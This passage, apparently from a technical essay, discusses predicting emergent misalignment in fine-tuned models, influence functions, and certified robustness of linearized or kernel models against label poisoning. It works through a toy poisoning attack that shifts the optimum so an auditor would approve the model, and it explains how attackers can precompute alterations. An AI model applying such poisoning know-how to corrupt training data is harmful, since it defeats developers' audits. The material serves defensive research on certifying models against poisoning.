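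Forecasts are possible for ordinary networks too. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* finds that, when all layers are trained, the rate of unsafe answers on medical questions predicts the rate on do-it-yourself questions, and the curve is much the same for different models. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) presents a method that forecasts behaviour before training. In one comparison, it took less than a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning. However, it predicted a rate of 23.2% for one unintended behaviour when the actual rate was 63.4%, so its forecasts can serve as a warning but are not accurate enough for an acceptance test.

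A kernel forecast might also work for an ordinary network that stays close to its linearization. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports first-order errors of at most 0.018 for two language models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on film reviews and a coin-flip task. These tasks are short, so the results are weak evidence about long answers to unrelated prompts.

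Calculating a training example's effect doesn't explain it either. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used approximate influence functions to choose training examples that raised or lowered the misalignment rate, but could not identify what made those examples influential. The most influential examples also differed between models. Linearizing the model could make the influence scores exact, but someone would still have to work out what the examples had in common.

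Convexity guarantees that retraining a linearized model to its optimum on corrected data removes all trace of the earlier data, under the same conditions as for training in instalments. The repaired model may still behave badly, but only because of the pretrained weights, the corrected data or the objective. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) tests whether earlier training has a lasting effect on a language model by fine-tuning it in two different orders.

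### Poisoned data

In a poisoning attack, someone alters the training data to make the model fail. Suppose an attacker changes C's target from 4 to 40. The optimum moves from $11/7$ to $47/7$, or about 6.71. Every seed and data order leads to the same wrong weight, and the gradient there is zero, so an auditor who receives the altered data would approve the model.

A known optimum can help an attacker. If the pretrained weights, the data and the objective are public, the attacker can calculate the effect of each alteration in advance. With an ordinary network, the attacker has to allow for variation between training runs.

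But a defender can do the same calculation for every possible attack of a limited size. If no such attack changes a prediction, the calculation is a certificate for that prediction. Label changes are the easiest case because the weights $s_j(x)$ stay the same. Take the three examples, add a fourth with a tangent feature of 1, and let every label be 1, where an attacker can flip labels to −1. If $\lambda = 1$ and the pretrained outputs are zero, an input with a tangent feature of 3 has an output of

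$$\frac{3 + 6 + 3 + 3}{8} = 1.875.$$

The sign of the output is the prediction. Flipping B's label lowers the output more than any other single flip, but only to 0.375, so the prediction stays the same. Flipping B and one other label lowers the output to −0.375, which reverses the prediction. The prediction is therefore certified against one flip but not two, and the defender can determine this by sorting the contributions, without retraining.

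### Certificates for wide networks

The published certificates rely on a theoretical result about very wide networks. As the layers of a randomly initialized network become infinitely wide, training it becomes equivalent to fitting a kernel model with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel. This kernel is the average inner product of tangent features over random starting weights.

Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, used this result to derive the first exact certificates against label flips for neural networks. They mainly studied graph networks, which classify items using the links between them. One dataset, Cora-ML, contains research papers linked by citations. In a version with two subject areas, they used 20 labelled papers for training. The table gives the percentage of 50 test predictions that stay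 the same when an attacker chooses the most damaging set of flips, with the standard deviation across five seeds:

| Flipped labels, out of 20 | Graph convolutional network (%) | Network that ignores the links (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4 ± 6.1 | 66.0 ± 5.1 |
| 2 | 55.6 ± 10.7 | 44.0 ± 5.8 |
| 3 | 46.8 ± 6.0 | 40.0 ± 5.2 |

The kernel doesn't depend on any particular starting weights, so the variation probably comes from which papers were labelled. The certificate requires a search whose time can grow exponentially with the number of labels, and the method works only for datasets up to about this size.

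Altered inputs are harder to handle because they change the kernel itself. In *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) bound each entry of the kernel matrix and look for the worst case within those bounds. On the two-subject version of Cora-ML, they trained on 20 labelled papers and tested on the other 1,215. They could certify some predictions even when the attacker could slightly alter all the labelled papers. The certificates were close to the true limit for small alterations but much looser for larger ones. For a linearized pretrained network, a defender would also have to bound how the network's tangent features change with the input.

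Label certificates have since become practical for much larger datasets. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) certified models trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. The models were support vector machines, another type of convex classifier, with a penalty so strong that every training example gets the same coefficient. Each prediction is then a vote of the training labels, weighted by similarity, and certification time no longer grows exponentially. Some test images kept their correct label against up to 1,000 flipped training labels, or 2% of the total.

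These certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks, but they hold with high probability for wide enough ones. A linearized network wouldn't need to be wide, because it is already a kernel model at its actual size. With squared error, the label calculation would be exact if it used the network's own tangent features.

The CIFAR-10 experiment comes close to this case. Its inputs were features from a pretrained network, and the infinitely wide network on top had one hidden layer and no non-linearity. The kernel of such a network is essentially the inner product of its inputs, so the certified model is effectively a linear head. The result is encouraging for linear heads, but certificates may not be as strong for a whole linearized network.

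### Certificates without convexity

A developer can also certify the predictions of ordinary networks by training each network on a separate shard of the data, as SISA does, and having them vote. Each altered record can change at most one vote, so a given number of altered records cannot overturn a large enough majority. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with 1,000 networks on CIFAR-10, half the test images were classified correctly and certified against 392 label flips. Each network learns from only about 50 labels, and the developer has to train and run all 1,000.

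Combining the two approaches reduces the number of models needed. Voting certificates normally assume that one flip is enough to change a model's vote, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculated how many flips each kernel model could withstand. With a strong ridge penalty, half the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images were safe against 219 flips with ten models and 173 with a thousand. Both figures are below the 392 for ordinary networks, although the measures and models differ. Convexity therefore saves computation here but doesn't clearly give a stronger guarantee.

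All of these certificates cover a limited number of changes to otherwise good data, and they certify one label for each test input. They wouldn't help against emergent misalignment when most of the training examples are harmful, or when the harm is in a long answer instead of a label.

Convexity makes it much easier to verify that a model minimizes its stated objective, but it helps developers judge the consequences of that objective only for inputs and attacks specified in advance. Developers therefore still have to test a linearized language model's behaviour as thoroughly as an ordinary model's.
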